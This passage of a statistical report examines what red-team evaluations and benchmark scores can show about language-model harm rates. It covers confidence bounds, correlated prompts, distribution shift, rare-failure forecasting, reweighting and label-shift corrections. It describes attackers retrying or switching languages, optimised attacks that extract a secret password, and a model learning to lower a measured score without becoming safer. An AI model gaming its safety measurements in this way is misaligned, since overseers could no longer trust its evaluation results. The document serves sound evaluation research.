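If a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a model that refuses them all has an upper bound of about 0.57%, or one in 174, on its failure rate for requests of that kind.

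Other fields use the same reasoning. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, engineers ran the reactor's shutdown software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000.

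*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In a red-team test, that depends on how many harmful replies the judge catches. If it catches only 80%, zero flags in 520 replies puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of flagged replies. Dividing by 0.8 gives the limit on the rate of harmful replies, about 0.72%.

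### How far should a clean result change someone's mind?

Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses. In one, the model has an unacceptable harm rate, u. In the other, its rate is half that, because developers often claim to have halved a harm. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − u) / (1 − u/2)]^n

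With 520 prompts and u at 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073. Someone who started with even odds would then give the worse hypothesis a probability of about 7%. With u at 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 0.974, and the probability falls only from 50% to 49%.

When harm is rare, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 because a clean result is likely under both hypotheses. At the higher rate, the worse model should fail about 5.2 times in 520 prompts and the better one 2.6 times, so seeing no failures helps distinguish them. At the lower rate, the expected numbers are 0.052 and 0.026, so either model would probably produce no failures.

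The table shows how many independent prompts a clean result needs to meet various standards. The figures follow from the two formulas above.

| Standard | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | Harm rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the worse hypothesis | 138 | 13,862 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 92,097 |
| A model this harmful has under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 29,956 |

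A hundredfold cut would suit a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. AdvBench is large enough for a tenfold cut at the higher harm rate, but about 90 times too small at the lower one. Comparing the worse model with one that never fails instead would roughly halve the numbers in the first three rows.

Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, and calculates that it is 1.4 times as strong when the worse model's harm rate, u, is 1%. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread because, at that rate, one failure is also evidence for the better model, as Kaur notes. The worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts. A clean result outweighs a failure that favors the worse model only when u is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range,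 the failure is the stronger evidence.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The families of near-copies in red-team logs also weaken a clean result. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 153, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to about 2%.

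Kaur calls this adjustment a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own failure rate. Under the same assumptions, that model gives a limit of about 1.2%. If prompts in a family always succeeded or failed together, there would be only about 21 independent trials, and the limit would be 13%. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive cautious limits for failure-free tests that allow for doubts about independence.

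Sampling several replies to each prompt creates a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five replies to each, and its model card reported that four prompts drew at least one reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Between four and 20 of the 1,640 replies were therefore judged that harmful. The rate per prompt was 1.2%, but the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, could have been from 0.24% to 1.2%.

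### Why the limit does not carry over to other prompts

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English and complies with every harmful request in Zulu. A red team tries 520 English requests and finds no failures. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then 0.57%, which is correct for English requests. But the failure rate in actual use equals the share of harmful requests that are in Zulu, whether that is 10% or 90%. Testing 52,000 English requests would lower the limit to 0.006% without changing the failure rate in actual use.

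A model's failures might all occur on kinds of prompts that the test rarely samples but users send constantly. A clean result therefore places no limit on the failure rate in use without a further assumption linking the test prompts to users' prompts.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, provide one such assumption for systems like Sizewell B's. They divide inputs into classes and assume that the tests in each class are typical of it. The upper limit then grows by at most this factor:

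scale factor = the largest value, over all classes, of (share in use / share in the test)

If five of the 520 requests had been in Zulu and the model had refused them all, the factor would be 0.10 / (5/520), or 10.4, and the limit would be about 6%. Adding 47 more Zulu requests would bring the limit back to its original value if the model refused those too. If the test had no Zulu requests, the team would have to allow for the model failing on every Zulu request, and the limit would be just over 10%.

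In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them of a rare kind, which puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.1%. If the rare kind grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of real demands, the limit rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind would keep the limit to about 0.22% after the same shift, so a few well-chosen tests can protect against a large error in the assumed mix. But someone still has to list the classes in advance, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

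### How far are benchmark prompts from ordinary queries?

Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and a neural network's representation of its meaning.

| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
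| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to one another as to users' queries. This is good evidence that the prompts don't represent ordinary use, as expected. The size of the gap is less informative, because a varied set of queries will have low similarity to almost anything. Textual similarity also doesn't measure how differently a model behaves on the two sets.

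Two further measures, which compared whole collections, confirmed that the two benchmarks differ from the user queries. The benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the queries, so a clean result on one does not reliably predict a clean result even on the other.

Kaur stresses that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how far these benchmarks are from real attacks. A benchmark could be far from ordinary conversation and close to what attackers type, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

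### The case for choosing attacks

Red-teamers have good reasons not to sample ordinary traffic. Attackers choose their prompts, and in the earlier example, those who discovered the weakness would all switch to Zulu. They can also retry, and a model failure rate of 0.57% per attempt gives an attacker a 90% chance of at least one success in 400 independent attempts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeated sampling affects the chance of a harmful reply, using 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful reply. After 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% had drawn at least one. False alarms may have inflated this figure, since a judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every reply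 were acceptable. But the same judge flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, so its false alarm rate was probably below one in 10,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses how to predict success over many attempts from a small number of them.

A failure rate that counts every failure equally also hides differences in severity. Safety engineers treat risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so one set of usable instructions for a biological weapon could matter more than thousands of rude replies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for them.

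Random samples also miss rare cases. Even if 100,000 random conversations contained no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. A targeted search can find such failures, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to occur.

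These arguments justify using curated attacks to show that a weakness exists, since one reproduced failure is enough. They also justify comparing models on known attacks, under the conditions in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The two attack success rates must estimate the same quantity, and the judge must measure it accurately for both models. Comparing success on one attempt with success on the best of many attempts is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

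The comparison also needs enough prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model, and that using AdvBench would give only a 23% chance. This assumes that the two models' results are independent. Testing both models on the same prompts would usually require fewer prompts.

The defence does not justify treating a success rate on curated attacks as the rate at which users, or even attackers, will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate needs a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, how common each attacker goal is, and what resources the attackers have. Misuse therefore has a target distribution too, though it is not average traffic. A red team that picked its prompts for variety or difficulty has not sampled from that distribution.

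A clean result from skilled attackers can still be strong evidence if they break unsafe models much more often than safe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would break safe models 85% of the time, its failure would cut the odds only by a factor of 1.5. The 90% figure has to come from running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a check. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it involves, because each prompt depends on earlier replies.

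### Forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in a test

A clean result doesn't show which prompts the model nearly answered and which it would never answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this missing information by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled reply contains the harmful behaviour. It then forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

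The method converts each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of a prompt's rarity, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to rarer prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in rarity divides −log p by a constant, where p is the prompt's elicitation probability. Suppose p is one in a million for the one-in-100 prompt and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 prompt. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the constant is 1.5. The line then predicts 2.67 for the one-in-10,000 prompt, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for the one-in-100,000 prompt, about 1.7%. A developer could use this method to forecast a failure that never occurred during testing.

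Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. A model generated 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others for several older Claude models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst case 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten, although the probabilities were usually tiny.

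A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues state that the forecasts assume test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release. They checked forecasts for prompt sets up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, but a popular chatbot receives billions of prompts.

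In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. Jones and colleagues had generated each set of requests from a single instruction, so their prompts were probably more alike than real ones. This may be why their forecasts were more often too high.

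Forecasts of rare harms can be too low when the test is missing a rare kind of prompt. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to results from ordinary attacks cannot predict how the model will respond to an optimised one. The same problem arises when a model is tested only in English and then prompted in Zulu.

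Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. A gentler version reduced the error about threefold on the toxic prompts. But the models had at most eight billion parameters, and the new test sets contained the same kinds of prompt as the training sets. Training could teach a model to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this and found no leaks in the longer replies they sampled.

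Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the large number of replies needed to measure each prompt's elicitation probability. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the change, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly alter the probability. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about the others.

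The forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but the test was easier than it sounds. It randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% to forecast the other 70%. The larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and most of its prompts were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in the smaller set.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests methods for directly estimating much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in small models with up to four layers. Some existing methods search for an input that triggers the event and return an estimate of exactly zero if they find none, which repeats the mistake of reading a clean result as proof of safety. The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. One that tended to overestimate did better when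 underestimates were penalized heavily, as they might be in an audit for catastrophic risks. All the methods estimate the probability for a specified distribution of inputs, so someone still has to choose the right distribution.

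## Can scores from an archive be reweighted to fit deployment?

Reweighting counts some test cases more than others so that the set matches a target distribution. It can fully correct an archive's base rate if the cases within each class resemble those in the target. Kinds of case that the archive lacks remain untested, and the corrected score is often much less precise than you would expect from the archive's size.

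### Weighting each class

To correct for label shift, an evaluator gives every case in a class the same weight:

weight = class's share of the target / class's share of the archive

Chuai and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,958 false and 201 true PolitiFact claims, so 90.7% were false. Matching a stream in which 10% of claims are false requires weighting each false claim by 0.10 / 0.907, or 0.11, and each true claim by 0.90 / 0.093, or 9.67. One true claim then counts as much as 88 false ones.

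The model's weighted accuracy is 56.2%, the same as the accuracy formula gave earlier from its sensitivity of 92.3% and specificity of 52.2%. Weighting also works for scores with no simple formula, such as average precision.

The cost is a loss of information, which survey statisticians measure like this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For these weights the effective sample size is 248, so the 2,159 claims estimate accuracy about as precisely as 248 claims drawn at random from the stream. The margin of error on accuracy grows from 1.3 percentage points to 6.2. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 201 true claims. Doubling the number of false claims would leave the effective sample size at 248, and keeping only 100 of them would reduce it only to 242. Doubling the number of true claims would raise it to about 495.

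The correction assumes that the archive and deployment differ only in base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that reweighting by class does not change the mix of cases within each class, so a reweighted archive of lurid rumours will still not resemble everyday mistakes.

### Correcting a model's probabilities

Some models give the probability that a claim is false instead of a verdict. A model trained on an archive learns the archive's base rate along with everything else, so its probabilities will be too high where falsehoods are rarer. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

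corrected odds = model's odds × (target odds / archive odds)

Gary King and Langche Zeng described this adjustment for logistic regression in 2001, and Marco Saerens and colleagues described it for classifiers in general in 2002. For a model trained on the PolitiFact claims, the odds that a claim is false are 9.74 to 1 in the archive and 1 to 9 in the target, so the correction divides the model's odds by 88. A claim the model rated 90% likely to be false becomes 9% likely, and one rated 99% becomes 53% likely. The correction doesn't change the order of the claims, but the model must now rate a claim above 98.9%, rather than 50%, for it to be more likely false than true.

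The correction adds the same constant to every claim's log-odds. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a small labelled sample of the target to set this constant so that the average corrected probability equals the sample's share of positives.

The formula works only if the original probabilities were calibrated on the archive, so that about 70% of the claims rated 70% likely to be false were false. GPT-5.4 mini's misleadingness scores are not calibrated probabilities, and nobody trained the model on a set with a known base rate that could be divided out.

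### Estimating the base rate without labels

Both corrections need the target's base rate, which evaluators often don't know. They can estimate it by running the judge on unlabelled cases from the target and counting the flags. Some flags will be wrong, but if the judge's error rates are known, the expected number of wrong flags is known too. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

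base rate = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This rearranges the earlier relation between a model's true failure rate and the rate a judge reports. The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police incident logs. Adjusting for errors found by human reviewers lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

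Suppose GPT-5.4 mini flags half of the claims in a stream. With its PolitiFact error rates, the estimated base rate of false claims is (0.5 + 0.522 − 1) / (0.923 + 0.522 − 1), or about 5%. But the share flagged changes little with the base rate. The model would flag 48% of claims if 1% were false and 52% if 10% were. A small error in specificity therefore changes the estimate a lot. The estimate would be zero if specificity were 50% and about 11% if it were 55%. Based on the 201 true claims, specificity could be anywhere from about 45% to 59%, so the base rate could be anywhere from zero to about 18%.

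To narrow this to within two points of 5%, an evaluator would need about 11,000 labelled true claims. Checking about 460 claims drawn at random from the stream would give the same precision without the model. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when correcting a judge's verdicts is more precise than using the same number of labels directly on target cases. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the judge can label unlimited cases, the correction is better only when the base rate is between 17% and 83%. At a base rate of 5%, both would have to be at least about 96%. The correction therefore helps least when falsehoods or harms are rare, although it can still be worthwhile if an archive already provides the labels.

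Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the idea to any number of classes. Their method, black-box shift estimation, has three steps:

1. On labelled archive cases, record how often each combination of true class and predicted class occurs.
2. On unlabelled target cases, record how often the model predicts each class.
3. Solve for the class weights that would turn the archive's predictions into the target's.

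With two classes, this gives the same answer as Rogan and Gladen's formula. In the example, the weights are about 0.05 for false claims and 10.2 for true ones, which again implies that 5% of the stream is false. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but its predictions must distinguish the classes to some extent. Lipton and colleagues prove that the possible error grows as the model gets worse at distinguishing them and as the archive and target differ more.

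The formula also fails when a judge never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check was triggered only by crashes and broken hard rules, and did not use the quality scores from the system's AI judge. No correction could recover the true defect rate because there were no flags to adjust.

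### Corrections that fail when the base rate changes

Some popular corrections assume that a flag is as likely to be right in the target as in the archive, or that the judge overcounts by the same amount in both. Lee and colleagues show that these methods become biased when the base rate changes, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The bias can be very large. On PolitiFact's claims, about 95% of those that GPT-5.4 mini flagged were false, as were 59% of those it did not flag. If we applied these percentages to the stream in which it flags half of all claims, we would estimate that 77% of the stream is false. Another method, used in prediction-powered inference (a way of combining a few human labels with many machine ones), corrects the share flagged by adding the archive's undercount. The model flagged 88.1% of the archive's claims and 90.7% were false, so this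 method would add 2.6 points to the stream's 50% and estimate that about 53% is false. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 5% from the same data. The first two methods work well when the labelled cases come from the target itself, but an archive's cases don't.

### Checking the assumption

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label-shift assumption is false. If the assumption holds, GPT-5.4 mini should flag at least 48% of any stream, because it would flag that share even if every claim were true. If it flagged only 30%, the formula would give a base rate of −40%. An impossible result like this means that the error rates have changed, and rounding it up to zero would hide the change.

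The misleadingness scores that Chuai and colleagues published fail a similar test. PolitiFact's true claims averaged 0.73, so any mixture of its true and false claims should average at least that. Posts without a matching Community Note averaged only 0.47, so no class weights can make the archive resemble them. Removing posts that contain no checkable claim might bring the rest closer to the archive, but the evaluator would have to do that before reweighting.

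Passing such a test doesn't prove the assumption, because changes in sensitivity and specificity can produce a plausible base rate. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a detector that judges whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the detector was right 14% of the time with its original cut-off and 87% with a cut-off chosen for that benchmark. A label-shift estimate could have been badly wrong there, because it would have relied on the share of positives at the cut-off that failed. Recalibrating with labelled cases helped when the base rate had changed but slightly reduced accuracy when it had not, and a user may not know which situation applies.

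### How close have corrected scores come to measured ones?

The clearest successes come from tests in which the assumption held by design. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of the comparisons and corrected its verdicts on the rest. Across 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested. The 95% intervals contained the measured win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The test supports the arithmetic, but because a random split makes the two parts alike, it doesn't show that error rates from one population can be used in another.

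Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering multiple subjects. Corrections for judge error worked fairly well in mathematics. In biology, a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models wrongly indicated, with high confidence, that the less accurate model was better. For one of the judges, Mistral Large, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. The correction formula divides by this number, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the share of answers flagged becomes an error of about 11 points in the result.

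Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, with an interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. In one of his simulations, where the number was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than using the judge's raw verdicts. Intervals should also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, does this by repeatedly resampling both the human-labelled answers and the test answers.

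Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested the probability correction on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. They used a procedure from Saerens and colleagues that estimates the target's base rates while correcting the probabilities. It corrects every probability using a guess at the base rates, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The procedure needs the base rates of the model's training data, which Jev does not have for these tasks, so they substituted its average predictions on a separate set of cases.

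They then resampled five labelled datasets to change the mix of classes. The correction reduced Jev's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. Those errors were 9.5 and 27.9 points before any shift, so most of the error remained. The correction had no statistically significant effect on the other three datasets, and recalibrating with labelled cases helped far more. Resampling also guarantees that each class keeps the same kinds of cases when the mix changes, so results on real deployment data could be worse.

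The evidence from medical imaging is more encouraging. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covers 30 classification tasks and finds that ignoring a change in disease prevalence can seriously harm calibration, cut-off choice and performance estimates. It reports that unlabelled images were enough to estimate the new prevalence accurately, and proposes adjusting classifiers to it. Image classifiers trained for one task may suit this method better than a general language model, because their training base rate is known and they often separate the classes well.

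### Weighting by the features of a case

An evaluator can weight the prompts given to an answering model by features such as topic, language or length. Each prompt's weight is how common its features are in deployment divided by how common they are in the archive. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this kind of correction in 2000 for training models on unrepresentative data. Class weights are of little use for an answering model because a prompt is not true or false in itself.

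Reweighting scores by features assumes that cases with the same features are equally likely to fail in the archive and in deployment. Suppose evaluators want to use a set of 1,000 prompts to estimate a chatbot's failure rate in deployment.

| Topic | Prompts in the set | Share in use | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 800 | 10% | 0.125 | 30% |
| Health | 180 | 20% | 1.11 | 10% |
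| Everyday matters | 20 | 70% | 35 | 5% |

The raw failure rate is 25.9% and the weighted rate is 8.5%. But the effective sample size is only about 40, because 20 everyday prompts represent 70% of use. The 5% failure rate on those prompts comes from one failure in 20. Chance variation in that rate alone could put the weighted rate anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

Evaluators sometimes cap large weights, which reduces random error but introduces a known distortion. With a cap of 10, the estimate would rise to 12%, because everyday prompts would count for less than their share.

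*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends taking the weights from usage logs where possible. Reweighting may change a model's score little if the model does about equally well on every topic. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), Llama 3 70B scored 79.7% on the MMLU benchmark with all 57 subjects weighted equally, 79.6% with all questions weighted equally, and 77.6% with extra weight on science and mathematics. The ranking of the 15 models did not change. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how auxiliary signals, such as an AI judge's scores, can make deployment-weighted estimates more precise. However, its experiments test scores for separate topics and difficulty levels rather than the weighted totals.

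Weighting can also use a prompt's whole text. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, converted programming prompts into numerical representations and estimated how typical each prompt was of each of two benchmark sets. They then reweighted four CodeLlama models' results on one set to predict the models' scores on the other. The predictions for CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to reference solutions, were off by only 1.1 points on average.

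That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the two sets seem to have had similar scores from the start. Several simpler methods made errors of equal size and opposite sign in the two directions, as they would if they just carried over the average from one set to the other. Those errors averaged about 1.7 points, so weighting probably removed only about a third of a small gap. Programming benchmarks also resemble one another much more than a fact-check archive resembles everyday conversation.

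It is difficult to choose which features to weight by. Weighting only by topic would treat a health rumour that went viral the same as an ordinary question about a headache. Adding more features makes the cases in each group more alike, but leaves fewer cases per group and more groups with none. If the archive's editors or testers selected cases because a model had failed on them, matching topics will not correct for that selection.

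### Kinds of case the archive does not contain

If the 20 everyday prompts were missing from the set, their weight would be undefined, because it would be 70% divided by zero. Politics and health prompts would still contribute 5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Everyday prompts could add anything from zero to 70 points, so the total would be between 5% and 75%. Software that rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100% would give 16.7%, which assumes without evidence that the chatbot fails as often on everyday prompts as on the rest.

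Lipton and colleagues require every class in the deployment data to appear in the archive. Shi and colleagues require the same of every kind of prompt, and suggest that very uneven weights indicate that the archive and the deployment data barely overlap. Extreme weights can reveal that the archive has too few cases of some kind, but they can't reveal a kind that is missing entirely, because it has no prompts to weight. Evaluators therefore need to look for deployment cases with no close match in the archive, as well as archive cases with large weights.

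A red-team set that contains only attacks is the extreme case. Suppose a model fails on 5% of its attacks, and attacks of this kind make up 1% of conversations. Failures on these attacks then occur in 0.05% of all conversations. The set doesn't measure the failure rate on the other 99%, which could be anything from zero to 100%, so the overall rate is between 0.05% and 99.05%. Reweighting can change how much each kind of attack counts, but it can't estimate how often the model fails on ordinary requests, such as a request for a recipe. The lower limit may still be useful, since a developer might find even 0.05% unacceptable.

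The same applies to the fact-check datasets without true claims and the failure-only logs described earlier.

### Reporting results when the base rate is unknown

When an evaluator can't determine the base rate, sensitivity and specificity with their intervals are more useful than a single accuracy figure, because readers can use them to calculate results for their own setting. For GPT-5.4 mini on the PolitiFact claims, sensitivity is between 91% and 93% and specificity is between 45% and 59%. The next table uses these figures to calculate results at several base rates. Its ranges reflect only the uncertainty in specificity, which is much larger than the uncertainty in sensitivity.

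| Share of claims that are false | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% (1.7–2.2%) | 53% (46–59%) |
| 5% | 9% (8–11%) | 54% (48–61%) |
| 10% | 18% (16–20%) | 56% (50–62%) |
| 30% | 45% (42–49%) | 64% (59–69%) |
| 50% | 66% (63–69%) | 72% (69–76%) |

Precision varies far more between rows of the table than within any row. A publisher who wants to know how many flags will be right should therefore first find out how common false claims are, which would help much more than collecting more PolitiFact claims.

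Some decisions need only a rough idea of the base rate. The full-sized GPT-5.4 is more accurate than the mini version, at their measured error rates, whenever fewer than about 90% of claims are false, which is likely for almost any stream of ordinary claims. Of the two reference checkers compared earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro is more accurate than Claude Opus 4.7 when fewer than about 19% of references are bad. A conference organiser who is sure that the share is below 10% can choose the more accurate checker without knowing whether it is 2% or 8%.

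Evaluators can also bound the base rate when they doubt that the archive's error rates hold in deployment. Suppose GPT-5.4 mini flags half of the claims in a stream as false, and its developers are confident only that it recognises ordinary true claims at least as well as it recognises PolitiFact's doubtful true ones. Its specificity would then be between 52% and 100%. If sensitivity stays at 92%, the base rate of false claims is between 5% and 54%. If sensitivity might be as low as 60% because everyday falsehoods are harder to spot, the upper limit rises to 83%.

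## Which ways of sampling avoid the distortion?

An evaluator who can draw new cases from the target distribution doesn't have to work out how an archive's editors chose theirs. Each case only needs a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample, which statisticians call its inclusion probability. This probability can vary between cases because the evaluator can correct for known differences, but nothing in the sample can make up for cases that had no chance of entering it.

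### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every case is equally likely to be included, so the sample's base rate, precision and accuracy are direct estimates of the target's. But when positives are rare, finding enough of them takes a lot of labelling. Tonneau and colleagues found that an average of 0.7% of random tweets were hateful. At that rate, 20,000 labelled tweets would include about 140 hateful ones. If three people label each tweet, that is about 430 judgements per hateful tweet.

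The precision of the results depends mainly on the number of positives. With 140 positives, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0.58% to 0.82%, and a detector's measured sensitivity has a margin of error of about seven points. Estimating a base rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 positives, which requires about 14,000 labels at a base rate of 0.7% and 960,000 at a base rate of one in 10,000.

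Random samples can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, if those failures are common enough. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three in 100,000 replies.

### Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose an automatic screen flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations as possibly harmful, and people then check 1,000 random conversations from the flagged group and 1,000 from the rest.

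To estimate the total, the evaluator counts each harmful conversation in the sample as standing for several in the population:

estimated number harmful = sum of (1 / inclusion probability) over the harmful cases in the sample

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, weights each sampled item by one divided by its chance of being selected. For example, if flagged conversations have a one in ten chance of being checked and unflagged ones have a one in 990 chance, each flagged conversation that is checked counts as 10 and each unflagged one counts as 990.

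| Group | Conversations | Checked | Found harmful | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 201 | | 2,990 |

The estimated base rate is 0.3%, and a third of it comes from a single harmful conversation found among the unflagged ones. If the checkers had found none in that group, the estimate would have been 2,000 harmful conversations, and if they had found two, it would have been 3,980. One case in 1,000 is compatible with a rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, or 25 to 5,500 harmful conversations among the unflagged. The flagged group contains about 2,000 more, so the total could be from about 2,000 to 7,500. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 1,040 to 4,940. Its lower end is implausible because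 it is below the number in the flagged group alone, and its upper end is much too low.

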